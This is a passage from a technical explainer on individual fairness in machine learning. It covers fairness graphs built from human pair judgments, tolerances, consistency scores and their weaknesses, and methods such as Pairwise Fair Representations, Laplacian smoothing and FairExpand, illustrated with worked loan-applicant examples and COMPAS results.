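Here h(x) is the probability that x gets the favourable outcome, and γ (gamma) is the gap that they permit on every pair. The excess, α(x, x′), is the amount by which a pair goes beyond γ, and it can't be negative. The other allowance, η (eta), limits the average excess:

(sum of w(x, x′) · α(x, x′)) / |A| ≤ η

The weight w(x, x′) is the share of the panel that wants the constraint, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs the panel saw.

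With γ at 0.1, the bank's excess is 0.05 for A and B, 0.15 for B and D, and 0.05 for C and E, or 0.25 in total. The officer judged 15 pairs, or 30 ordered pairs, so the average excess is 0.25/30, or about 0.008, and the bank meets even a limit of 0.01. Averaged over only the three edges, the excess is 0.083, ten times as much. A value of η therefore means little unless we also know how many of the pairs the respondents called alike.

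The two allowances also protect people differently. If η is 0, no pair's gap may exceed γ. If γ is 0 and η is 0.02, the gaps may add up to 0.6, and the bank can distribute them as it likes. It could put each joined pair 0.2 apart, or it could treat A and B identically, treat C and E identically, and put B and D 0.6 apart. A program that searches for the most accurate system will choose whichever distribution reduces accuracy least, even if that puts the entire gap on one pair.

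To find the most accurate system within these limits, Jung and colleagues set up a game between two players. One player raises the penalty for each constraint the current system violates. The other picks the yes-or-no classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. After many rounds, the program mixes all the classifiers from the game, and a person's score is the share of them that give her the favourable outcome. Jung and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest possible error. They also prove that, with enough people and pairs, the average excess in a random sample is close to the population average, though this guarantee doesn't extend to any particular pair.

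### What the students' answers cost

Jung and colleagues applied this to their 43 students' answers about COMPAS defendants. For each student, they trained a separate system with η at 0 and varied γ from 0 to 1. With γ at 1, the answers have no effect, and the system was wrong about 32% of defendants. They give the worst error under the students' constraints as 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. (Predicting that nobody will reoffend also satisfies every constraint, and would be wrong only 46% of the time.)

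Any set of answers can raise the error only so much. If a system follows the most accurate model 30% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, any two people's chances of a positive prediction differ by at most 0.3. It therefore satisfies every possible constraint at γ = 0.3, with an error of 0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 45%. For some students, satisfying the constraints from their answers led to about as much error as this kind of mixture at every value of γ. Other students' answers allowed much smaller gaps with hardly any extra error.

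The number of constraints accounts for roughly half of the variation in error at γ = 0.3, where the correlation between the two was about 0.69. It doesn't explain the range of nearly 8 percentage points, mentioned earlier, among students with about 16 constraints each. Jung and colleagues compare this range with the 18 points between 32% and 50%. But at γ = 0.3, no set of constraints needs to raise the error by more than about 13 points, so the students differed even more than that comparison suggests.

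The error was less closely related to the number of constraints that join a defendant who was arrested again to one who wasn't, with a correlation of 0.49. A system that treats such a pair alike can't be right about both defendants. But constraints can also increase the error when both defendants had the same outcome, which may explain the weaker correlation. If neither was arrested again, but one has ten earlier convictions and the other has none, the model would normally give them very different scores. Forcing those scores together also affects its predictions for everyone with a similar record.

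In the pooled experiment described earlier, Jung and colleagues set γ to 0 and varied only η, and the program reached the lowest possible error with an average violation of about 25%. They conclude that a quarter of the 1,432 constraints cause all the difficulty, but this depends on how they counted the constraints, which they don't explain. The 43 students judged 50 pairs each, which makes 2,150 answers. If each "equal" answer counts as one constraint, the students called 67% of the pairs equal. If each counts as two, one for each ordering of the pair, as in the formula above, they called 33% equal. The second count gives about 17 equal pairs per student, close to the 16 in the example above, but that doesn't establish which count Jung and colleagues used.

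The 25% is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose the most accurate system gives each defendant a definite yes or no, so it treats any two defendants either identically or oppositely. If each pair counts as one constraint, the system treats 25% of the students' "equal" pairs differently. If each pair counts as two, treating a pair differently breaks only one of them, so the system treats 50% of the pairs differently. A system that predicts reoffending for 46% of defendants would also treat about half of all random pairs differently, so in the two-constraint case the students' choices would agree with the system no better than random pairs do. And if the system mixes several classifiers, the same average could come from small violations of nearly every constraint. The experiment does show that the program could avoid losing any accuracy by breaking some of the constraints, but "a quarter"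 is a loose estimate of how many.

### Asking people for the tolerance

Jung and colleagues varied the tolerance themselves, without asking the students. Shah asked people about it directly in the second survey mentioned earlier. Thirty black respondents judged pairs of African-American defendants, and thirty white respondents judged pairs of Caucasian defendants. Each saw 200 pairs that a fitted distance had classed as similar, which gave 12,000 answers. The card for each pair showed the two profiles without race, a risk score for each defendant, and the difference between the scores. Respondents said whether that difference was acceptable for similarly situated defendants. Shah selected the pairs from five ranges of score gap to include both small and large differences.

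Shah estimated each respondent's tolerance by fitting a curve to their answers and finding the gap they were equally likely to accept or reject. Shah also estimated it by raising a cutoff in steps of 0.01 for as long as the respondent had accepted at least 90% of the gaps below it.

| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Median tolerance, fitted curve | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median tolerance, 90% cutoff | 0.035 | 0.060 |
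| Middle half of respondents, 90% cutoff | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Share of all gaps accepted | 42% | 50% |

The black panel's medians are lower, but that alone doesn't establish a difference between the populations. Shah's interval for the difference between the 90%-cutoff medians includes zero (−0.035 to 0.075). A test comparing the two panels gave p-values of 0.05 for the fitted curves and 0.14 for the cutoffs. Even clear evidence that the white panel accepted larger gaps would be hard to interpret, because the panels judged different defendants. The reason could be the respondents, the defendants or the pairs that the fitted distances selected.

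Cutoffs varied more within each panel than between panels. In the black panel, a quarter of respondents had a cutoff of 0.02 or less, and a quarter had one of 0.10 or more. A tolerance equal to the panel's median is too loose for about half of its members. The fitted-curve figure is also loose for the typical respondent, who would reject a gap of that size half the time. Choosing 0.02 instead would satisfy about three quarters of the black panel by the 90% standard. Shah did not publish the individual answers, so other researchers can't try different rules on them.

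Lay people also set strict limits in a study of credit ratings. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, interviewed people without AI expertise and analysed the answers of 26. Participants chose which features to protect, picked a fairness measure for each, and stated the highest level of unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. They accepted an average of 6% for the rule that changing a person's age should not change the outcome, and 3.2% for equal error rates between foreign and other workers. The usual expert benchmarks are 10% or 20%. Some participants accepted much more unfairness on measures they had designed themselves, in one case 40%.

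These percentages are limits on overall measures of fairness, so a bank can't use them as score gaps between two people. Luo and colleagues may also have encouraged low answers by asking how much "unfairness" people would accept, since few people want to accept much of it. Shah's respondents saw actual gaps, which is closer to what an edge requires, but their instructions also described an unacceptable gap as one where the model treats similar people unfairly.

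### Tolerances add up along a chain

At a tolerance of 0.1, A's score may be 0.1 above B's, and B's may be 0.1 above D's, so A's may be 0.2 above D's. The largest gap a graph permits between two people is the sum of the tolerances along the shortest path between them. Shah writes this as ρ(u, v) and caps it at 1, because scores run from 0 to 1. If no path connects two people, ρ is 1, and the graph doesn't limit the gap between them.

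Long chains therefore protect people very little. At a tolerance of 0.039, two people 26 edges apart can have scores of 0 and 1. The uncertainty in Shah's survey looks small for one edge, but it is multiplied by the number of edges between two people. If the right tolerance is 0.063 instead of 0.039, the scores of two people ten edges apart may differ by 0.63 instead of 0.39.

### The smallest change that satisfies a graph

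If a bank's scores break some edges, how much does it have to change them? Shah measures the change by the largest movement in anybody's score, and gives a formula for the smallest possible value:

r = ½ · max over all pairs of ( |h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v) )

If no pair exceeds its limit, r is 0. The factor of ½ comes from moving both people's scores towards each other. In Shah's example, two people have scores of 0 and 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.1. The scores are 0.3 too far apart, so each must move by 0.15, to 0.15 and 0.25. Tightening the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.1 can therefore require a movement of 0.15, while loosening it from 0.1 to 0.4 never requires any.

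For the six applicants, again with a tolerance of 0.1, four pairs exceed their limits:

| Pair | Gap | Permitted | Too far apart by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B–D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A–D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C–E | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The largest excess is 0.20, for A and D, who have no edge between them. At least one of their scores therefore has to move by 0.10 or more. If the bank had checked only the three edges, it would have found a largest excess of 0.15 and expected a move of half that, 0.075, to be enough.

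To find person u's new score, we compute a ceiling of h(v) + ρ(u, v) and a floor of h(v) − ρ(u, v) from each person v. Her new score is halfway between her lowest ceiling and her highest floor, counting her current score as both a ceiling and a floor. D's lowest ceiling is her current score, 0.55, and her highest floor is 0.75, from A (0.95 − 0.20), so her new score is 0.65.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
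|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.20 |

Every joined pair is now exactly 0.1 apart. C and E moved by only 0.025 each, because the method treats unconnected parts of the graph separately, and F, who has no edges, didn't move. D has overtaken C, which fits the officer's view that D is the stronger applicant, although no edge required it.

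Shah points out that several repairs can share the same largest movement but differ in how well their scores predict outcomes. A bank could choose the most accurate one. The formula covers only the people in the graph, so the bank needs a rule for extending the changes to next week's applicants.

### The consistency score

Researchers often summarise how well a system obeys a graph in one number. The consistency score that Lahoti and colleagues use is one minus the average gap across the edges:

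consistency = 1 − ( sum of |h(i) − h(j)| · W(i, j) ) / ( sum of W(i, j) )

W is the graph's adjacency matrix. A consistency of 1 means joined people are treated identically. The bank's original gaps are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15, which average 0.183, so its consistency is about 0.82. After the repair, all three gaps are 0.10, and consistency is 0.90.

The result can be different if we use decisions instead of probabilities. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Before the repair, it lends to A, B, C and D. C gets a loan and E doesn't, so their edge has a gap of 1, and the other two edges have gaps of 0. Consistency is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. After the repair, C has 0.575 and E has 0.475, so the same four people get loans and consistency is still 0.67. The repair made the scores more consistent, but E, whom the officer considers C's equal, still doesn't get a loan.

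An average can also hide one bad pair. Gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a consistency of 0.90, and so do gaps of 0, 0 and 0.3. The share of edges over the tolerance separates these cases: at 0.1, it is zero for the equal gaps and one third for the unequal ones. But the choice of tolerance strongly affects this share. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compared several systems that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Two of them had violation rates of 19% and 18% at a tolerance of 0.005, but 48% and 32% at a tolerance of 0.001. (They measured each person against the average of similar people, not against one person at a time.)

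Because the score averages over edges, it also gives more weight to people in large classes. A class of 100 people has 4,950 edges, and a class of ten has 45. In a graph with only these two classes, the small one supplies less than 1% of the edges, so the bank could treat the ten people in it very unequally and still have a consistency above 0.99. Averaging first within each class or for each person would prevent this.

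The score also doesn't reflect the direction of a gap. After the repair, B is 0.1 above D, and C is 0.1 above E. Each edge is within the tolerance, but on both edges between the groups, the immigrant has the lower score. A bank could score one group lower by the full tolerance on hundreds of edges without violating any. We can detect this by averaging the signed gaps across the edges between groups. Accidental gaps would tend to cancel out, but here the average is the full 0.1 against immigrants. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) similarly adapts measures of individual unfairness to show how the harm is distributed between groups, while keeping the evidence about each individual.

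### Other measures with the same name

A published "consistency score" may not be based on human judgments. The one in AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of her nearest neighbours in the data, five by default. If we used only credit scores to find neighbours, C's nearest would be D, although the officer judged the two not alike. Treating C and D the same would raise the bank's score, but treating B and D the same, as the edge between them requires, would not.

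Comparing a person with the average of her neighbours also lets gaps cancel out. Suppose B has a score of 0.5, and the two people she resembles have scores of 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so B appears to be treated with perfect consistency, although she is 0.5 away from both. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) mentions a similar concern from Waller and colleagues, that averaging may obscure unfairness to individuals, but keeps the measure because it is simple. Zhao and Ng prove that the gap between a person and her neighbours' average is small if her gap with each neighbour is small, and warn that the reverse need not hold. They therefore also report the average gap between pairs.

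A score for each person is useful because it shows who may have a complaint, but different versions of the score may pick out different people. Zhao and Ng compared their version, which uses probabilities and gives closer neighbours more weight, with Waller and colleagues' version, which uses yes-or-no predictions. On COMPAS, the correlation between the two was close to zero in many of their tests.

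People without edges are another problem for such scores. Zhao and Ng count each person as one of her own neighbours, so someone with no others, like F, matches her neighbours' average exactly and gets a perfect result. If 60 of 100 people have no edges and the system violates the tolerance for the other 40, the violation rate is 40% overall but 100% among people with edges. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting the share of people with at least one edge and giving separate results for them.

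### Perfect scores for useless systems

The easiest way to get a consistency of 1 is to give everyone the same score. Fleisher calls it "universal rejection" when a university turns everyone down, and notes that applicants who could have succeeded there would be right to complain. A method can also end up treating nearly everyone the same by accident. In a simulated admissions task with 203 features, Lahoti and colleagues found that a rival method beat theirs on consistency because it accepted virtually every applicant. Given one applicant who would succeed and one who wouldn't, the rival method would rank them correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also seemed to treat the two groups equally, so the problem didn't show up in the group fairness measures either.

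Less extreme cases are harder to spot. A system that accepts 90% of applicants at random gives two random people the same decision 82% of the time. A consistency of 0.82 would therefore be no better than chance for that system, but well above chance for one that accepts half of the applicants, where random pairs would score 0.50.

Shah shows that a system can also satisfy the edges without changing a single decision. The method is to shrink every score towards one half:

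new score = ½ + a · (old score − ½)

If a is 0.1, scores of 0.30 and 0.80 become 0.48 and 0.53. The gap falls from 0.50 to 0.05, but the scores are still on opposite sides of one half. Shah applied this to a system trained on the COMPAS data, using the survey's medians, 0.039 and 0.063, as tolerances. The last row of the table is for a system Shah trained with these tighter tolerances instead.

| System | Accuracy | Similar pairs over the tolerance | Brier loss |
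|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.2113 |
| Shrunk by half (a = 0.5) | 68.1% | 2.0% | 0.2243 |
| Shrunk to a tenth (a = 0.1) | 68.1% | 0% | 0.2439 |
| Trained with tighter tolerances | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.2183 |

Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. Lower is better, and giving everyone a score of one half results in a loss of 0.25. At a = 0.1, the scores are therefore hardly more informative than a constant score of one half.

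If we looked only at accuracy and violations, shrinking the scores by half would seem better than training with tighter tolerances, since it wins on both. Only the Brier loss shows what it costs. How much this matters depends on how a court uses the scores. If it releases everyone below one half, shrinking the scores changes nothing for any defendant, and the improvement in fairness exists only on paper. If a judge reads the scores as probabilities, defendants do look more alike, but the judge learns much less about each of them. (As noted earlier, the distances behind these violation rates no longer represent what Shah's annotators meant.)

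Pairs that respondents judged different offer another check, provided the researcher recorded the "no" answers. The officer said no to 12 pairs, so we can compare the average gap on those pairs with the average gap on her three edges:

| Bank's scores | Consistency | Average gap on edges | Average gap on the other pairs | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.183 | 0.358 | 0.51 |
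| Repaired | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.321 | 0.31 |
| Shrunk to a tenth | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.51 |
| Everyone gets 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | None |

The repaired scores come third on consistency alone. But shrinking reduces all gaps in the same proportion, so the ratio in the last column stays at 0.51, while the repair lowers it to 0.31. The ratio helps to tell a system that follows the officer's judgments from one that has stopped distinguishing between people. It doesn't measure fairness, because a "no" means only that two people need not be treated alike.

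### What an honest report includes

Anyone who claims that a system satisfies a fairness graph should report at least the following:

- The tolerance, who chose it, and the results at a few other values. If the number came from a survey, readers also need to know how much the respondents differed.
- The average gap, the share of edges over the tolerance and the largest gap, each for both scores and final decisions.
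- Results for people whom the system never saw in training. Lahoti and colleagues tested on such people, whereas Jung and colleagues measured the students' constraints on the same records they had used for training. Holding back random pairs is not enough. If the officer puts A, B and D in one pile and we hold back only the pair A–D, a system trained to treat A like B and B like D will do well on A–D automatically.
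- The gaps on pairs that respondents judged different, with the share of people who get the favourable outcome and a measure such as Brier loss. It also helps to show what a system that treats everyone the same would score.
- Coverage by group. In the officer's graph, all three applicants with long records have an edge, but only two of the three immigrants do. The number of edges between groups matters as well.
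- The average gap between groups with its sign, so that readers can see whether the same group keeps getting the lower score.
- Separate results for edges that respondents drew and edges that a fitted distance added. A system can do well on the added edges simply because it uses the same features as the distance.
- The number of answers, the share that were "alike", and whether each of those counts as one constraint or two.

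## Training a system on a sparse graph

Lahoti and colleagues extend a few judgments to the rest of a bank's applicants without fitting a distance function. Their method, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), replaces each person's recorded features with a shorter list of numbers, chosen so that people joined by an edge get similar numbers. An ordinary prediction model then learns from these lists.

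### Two graphs pulling on the same numbers

PFR starts with two graphs of the same people. It builds one from the data by joining each person to the few people whose records are most similar, ignoring protected attributes such as race. Closer neighbours get heavier edges. The other graph is the fairness graph, which can leave out most people.

For each graph, the program adds up the squared distances between the new numbers of joined people, multiplied by the weights of the edges. It then looks for the new numbers that minimise

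(1 − γ) · (loss on the data's graph) + γ · (loss on the fairness graph)

The data's graph is there to preserve what the records say about people, and the fairness graph to correct it. The researcher chooses γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the judgments count. (It has nothing to do with the γ that Jung and colleagues use for a permitted gap.)

The six loan applicants have two features, a credit score and a long or short record. Let us measure the score in hundreds of points and count a short record as 1 and a long one as 0. PFR computes each new number as a weighted sum:

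new number = a · score + b · record

If b is 0.6 times a, having a short record counts the same as 60 points, which is the allowance the officer actually makes. The program has to find a and b from the edges alone.

Her three edges give the loss on the fairness graph. A and B differ by 0.2 in score, B and D by 0.8 and a short record, and C and E by 0.6 and a short record. The loss is therefore

(0.2a)² + (0.8a − b)² + (0.6a − b)² = 1.04a² − 2.8ab + 2b²

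For the data's graph, we join each applicant to the one with the nearest credit score and give every edge a weight of 1. The edges are A–B, C–D and E–F, and the loss is 0.30a² − 0.2ab + b². (E is equally far from D and F, so we pick F.)

### The graph Laplacian

With hundreds of features, nobody wants to write out such sums by hand. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that produces them automatically. To build it, we put each person's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 wherever an edge joins two people. For the officer's graph:

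| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying B's row by the six credit scores gives 2 × 7.2 − 7.4 − 6.4 = 0.6, which is B's lead over D minus her deficit to A. F's row contains only zeros, so she has no influence on the result.

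For any list x with one number per person, xᵀLx is the sum of the squared gaps across the edges. For the credit scores, this is 0.2² + 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.04, the coefficient of a² above. For the records, it is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the coefficient of b². When edges have weights, each person's diagonal entry in L is the sum of the weights on their edges, and each squared gap is multiplied by its edge's weight.

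### Finding the weights

Setting a and b to 0 would make every gap vanish, but everyone would look the same. PFR rules this out by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The best weights are then an eigenvector of a matrix, meaning a list of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a single factor. For γ = 1, the matrix has 1.04 and 2 on the diagonal and −1.4 in the other two cells. Its smallest factor is 0.04, which is also the loss, and the matching eigenvector is a = 0.81 and b = 0.58. With these weights, a short record counts for 71 points.

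The table shows how the result depends on γ. The last three columns give the gaps, in points, between pairs of applicants after the allowance.

| γ | Allowance for a short record | B–D | C–E | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 66 | 46 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 21 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 | 71 | 9 | 11 | 61 |

C and D look almost identical without the judgments. Adding the judgments moves C next to E and B next to D, as the officer wanted. At γ = 1 the program overshoots because it also pushes B and D closer together, although she tolerates the 20-point gap between them. Setting γ = 0.5 almost recovers her 60, but this is a coincidence.

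With more features, the program keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest stretching factors, and each supplies one of the new numbers. The same weights then apply to people whom nobody has judged and who have no edges in the graph. For example, G, who has a short record and a score of 660, gets the equivalent of 719 points at γ = 0.5, one point below B.

But because this version of PFR uses the same weights for everyone, it makes the same allowance for everyone. If a short record mattered only for young applicants, it could not learn that unless the data had a separate column for being young with a short record. Lahoti and colleagues derive a more flexible version but leave testing it to later work. PFR also doesn't guarantee any tolerance. It moves C and E close together and relies on the prediction model to give similar people similar scores, which a model with a sharp cut-off may not do.

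### A constraint that changes on the way

The published derivation contains a slip that matters to anyone reusing the method. Lahoti and colleagues first constrain the new numbers, writing ZᵀZ = I, where Z has one column per person, but they then solve the problem with the constraint VᵀV = I, where V contains the weights. Lahoti repeats both versions in her thesis.

The first constraint can't be satisfied as written, because it would require every person's list of new numbers to be at right angles to everyone else's, and there are more people than dimensions. The intended constraint is probably ZZᵀ = I, which fixes how much each new number varies across people and prevents the new numbers from duplicating each other.

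That still differs from requiring VᵀV = I. Suppose the bank's file also has a column for past bankruptcies, and none of the six applicants has had one. Under VᵀV = I, the program can put all its weight on that column, which makes everyone's new number 0 and the loss 0 too. ZZᵀ = I rules this out because it requires the squares of the six new numbers to add up to 1.

Real datasets have many columns that nearly repeat each other or hardly vary. In the COMPAS data, 117 combinations of the 429 features are enough to reproduce the records with an error of at most 1%, so defendants barely differ in the remaining directions, which are also the ones with the smallest loss. The reported results show that PFR still kept useful information, but a researcher who applies it to new data should check that the new numbers still differ between people.

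### How few judgments were enough

In 2019, Lahoti and colleagues tested how much of the fairness graph PFR needs. They trained it on smaller and smaller parts of the graph, then measured consistency on people who weren't in the training data.

The training set of simulated university applicants had 600 people, which gives 360,000 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. With 600 of these pairs, or 0.17%, consistency was already 90%. The AUC, which is the chance that the system ranks someone who succeeds above someone who fails, was 95%.

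A real panel may need to give more answers. The simulated judge never made a mistake, and its answers came from one simple formula per group over the same features that PFR used. A few hundred answers can reveal such a pattern, but real people may disagree, change their minds or consider facts that the file leaves out.

The neighbourhood data, where residents' star ratings replaced pair judgments, were harder. PFR reached 59% consistency with ratings for 10% of the training neighbourhoods, and 68% with ratings for all of them. It needed ratings for 30 to 40% of them to come close to the best results. Because an edge needs a rating at both ends, 10% of the neighbourhoods supply only about 1% of the edges, and 40% supply about 16%.

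On COMPAS, even a very sparse graph gave results within a few percentage points of the best. This is weaker evidence for sparse graphs than it seems, because PFR did no better on COMPAS than rival methods that can't use edges. If the full graph brings little benefit, removing most of its edges will do little harm.

All of these tests removed answers, and none added wrong ones. Lahoti and colleagues say that when judges disagree, PFR loses its advantage but does no worse than other methods. Judging from the six applicants, it could do worse. If the officer mistakenly says yes to A and F, who are 200 points and a short record apart, the allowance at γ = 1 rises from 71 points to 134, and D overtakes A. Because the loss squares each gap, one false edge between very different people can outweigh several correct ones. A single mistake would matter less in a graph with thousands of edges than in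 a sparse one.

### When judgments cost accuracy

Raising γ increased consistency with the fairness graph on all three datasets. It also raised accuracy for both groups of simulated applicants. On the neighbourhood and COMPAS data, accuracy rose for the protected group but fell slightly for the unprotected group, and overall AUC fell by a few percentage points.

Lahoti and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the edges with the recorded outcomes. If C and E both repaid their loans, an edge between them helps the model learn that a short record doesn't predict default. Edges reduce accuracy when many of them join people with different outcomes, since the system can't predict similar outcomes for two such people and be right about both.

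The gain on the simulated data is weak evidence about human judgments, because the simulated judge had learned from the applicants' true results and its edges were bound to agree with those results. An ordinary model might not have needed the edges if it had been given each applicant's group, because it would have learned from the outcomes how much one group's scores were inflated. But Lahoti and colleagues compared PFR with a system trained on the original data without the group.

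The losses in accuracy on the real data are also hard to interpret, because accuracy there means agreement with the records. A system that corrects for biased policing will appear less accurate even when it assesses people's conduct better. But a wrong edge would lower measured accuracy in the same way. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask respondents again about the edges that reduce accuracy the most.

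On the neighbourhood data, PFR was the only method that improved consistency with the fairness graph, but in doing so it became less consistent with the data's own graph. Residents' judgments about which places were alike differed from what the records showed, and Lahoti and colleagues let the system's designer decide which should take priority.

PFR also nearly equalised error rates and rates of positive predictions between groups, although its formula has no term for groups. This is less surprising for COMPAS, because following a between-group quantile graph already means treating the groups alike on average.

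### Smoothing finished scores

A bank may already have a system that it can't or doesn't want to retrain. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, leave the system alone and adjust its scores afterwards. They look for new scores f that stay close to the old scores y but differ little across edges, by minimising

(sum of squared changes to the scores) + λ · fᵀLf

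The number λ sets how much the edges count. The solution is f = (I + λL)⁻¹y, where I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The bank's six scores come out like this:

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old scores) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.768 | 0.529 | 0.748 | 0.521 | 0.20 |
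| Extremely large | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.525 | 0.767 | 0.525 | 0.20 |

At λ = 1, E's score reaches 0.50, which is enough for a loan if that is the cut-off. B and D are still 0.11 apart, slightly over a tolerance of 0.1, because the formula weighs all the gaps together without limiting any one of them. As λ grows, the scores of people linked by a chain of edges move towards the same value, while F's score stays the same. A and D end up with equal scores, although the officer said they were not alike.

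For a new applicant, Petersen and colleagues keep everyone else's adjusted score fixed and update only hers. If new applicant G starts at 0.50 and has edges to A, B and D, her new score at λ = 1 is (0.50 + 0.863 + 0.775 + 0.663) / 4, or 0.70. But if the graph contains only the officer's own answers, G has no edges and keeps her 0.50. Smoothing therefore requires a new judgment or a fitted distance for every newcomer, while PFR can use the newcomer's features alone.

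The graph in Petersen and colleagues' method can hold an annotator's yes-or-no answers, but their experiments used fitted distances. In one experiment, a model rated 663 words and 94 names as positive or negative. A fair model should rate all names alike. Enforcing a version of Dwork and colleagues' formula on every pair took seven minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. Smoothing was also more accurate. At one setting, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 89.4% under the full set of constraints. It still satisfied every constraint between two names, and the constraints it broke involved words that were far apart.

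They also smoothed the outputs of BERT, a language model, on two tasks. In the first, BERT predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Swapping names and pronouns left 94.2% of its predictions unchanged before smoothing and 98.6% after, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.0%. In the second, BERT classified comments as toxic or not. Smoothing raised the share of comments classified the same way for all 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "muslim", from 61.4% to 83.5%, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.3%.

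The plain Laplacian gives more weight to people with many edges, so Petersen and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for this. On the names, the plain version brought scores closer together overall, but the corrected one left a smaller gap between typically white and typically African-American names. They suggest that the plain version may barely change the scores of a small group in a thinly populated part of the graph. A panel's graph could easily have such a group, since random questions produce few edges for minorities.

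Researchers have since used the same penalty during training, as *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024) describes. Zhao and Ng train with a variant that penalises each person's distance from the average of her neighbours, so gaps in opposite directions can again cancel out. On income data, the variant and the plain Laplacian performed almost identically. At similar violation rates, both had a balanced accuracy (which weights the two outcomes equally) of between 73% and 74%. On COMPAS, the variant's strongest setting reduced the average gap between joined people from 0.28 to 0.09.

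Zhao and Ng built the graph from features, so they could link nearly everyone in the income data, where 98.5% of people in the test had at least one neighbour and the typical person counted as similar to roughly 5 to 10% of the others. In a small mortality dataset, a quarter of people had no neighbour. A graph made only of human answers would usually leave far more people without neighbours, and neither penalty would directly apply to them.

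### Letting a program add edges

FairExpand, which Salganik and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to fill in the graph. It is meant for people or items that already form a network, such as researchers who write papers together. The network is separate from the fairness graph. A graph neural network, a model that combines each node's features with those of its neighbours in the network, learns to sort the nodes into classes. FairExpand then alternates between two steps:

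1. Train the model to classify correctly, with a Laplacian penalty for treating nodes differently if an edge in the current fairness graph joins them.
2. Train a second model to predict missing fairness edges from the results, and add some of them to the graph.

The second model treats a pair nobody has asked about as unknown rather than as a no. Even so, with few edges to learn from, it mostly proposed edges between nodes that already had edges, and gave all other pairs a 50% probability. Salganik and colleagues therefore add ten edges per round for 15 rounds, eight that the model rates as likely and two chosen at random.

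One of the six tests used the Coauthor data, with 18,333 nodes and 50 starting edges. The F1 score measures how well the model classifies, and a perfect score is 1. Bias is the sum of the squared differences in treatment over all pairs of test nodes, each weighted by the pair's similarity.

| Training | F1 score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.92 | 32,624 |
| Starting edges only | 0.88 | 8,021 |
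| With likely edges added | 0.82 | 5,141 |
| With likely and random edges added | 0.78 | 2,780 |

The full method removed more than 90% of the bias, but the starting edges alone removed three quarters of it and lowered F1 much less. Salganik and colleagues compare methods with a balance score that weights the share of F1 preserved at 70% and the share of bias removed at 30%. They report 0.84 for the full method and 0.81 for the starting edges alone. But when we put the averages from the table into their formula, we get 0.87 for the full method and 0.90 for the starting edges, which puts the starting edges ahead.

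PFR, included for comparison, reduced bias on the same data to 21, but its F1 score was only 0.46. As with the consistency score, a system can do extremely well on the bias measure by hardly distinguishing between people.

### Edges that nobody drew

Salganik and colleagues simulated an expert's answers in these experiments instead of asking people to judge pairs. They computed every similarity from the nodes' features, kept the pairs above a threshold, and drew the starting edges from those at random. In a further test, they computed similarities from half of the features and trained the classifier on the other half. Bias still fell from 27,114 to 4,023, and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.86. This shows that the method doesn't depend on using the same features for both steps, but not that it can extend human judgments, which may follow no pattern in the features.

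The random edges are especially doubtful. Over 15 rounds, FairExpand added about 30 of them to the Coauthor graph. Only 7,811 of some 60 million pairs in the training data were above the similarity threshold, so a random pair had about a one in 7,700 chance of being similar. The random edges therefore almost certainly all joined nodes that the study would not have counted as similar. Yet replacing some of the likely edges with these cut the bias nearly in half, probably because pulling random nodes together makes the model treat everybody more alike, which lowers the measured bias. Salganik and colleagues defend the random edges as controlled noise that spreads fairness to new parts of the graph. They did not report whether the gaps between dissimilar nodes shrank just as much, which would help show which explanation is right.

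The expansion also reached few new nodes. Of the nodes with an edge in the final fairness graph, 57% already had one at the start. If the 50 starting edges joined 100 different nodes, about 175 nodes had an edge in the final graph, or 1% of the total.

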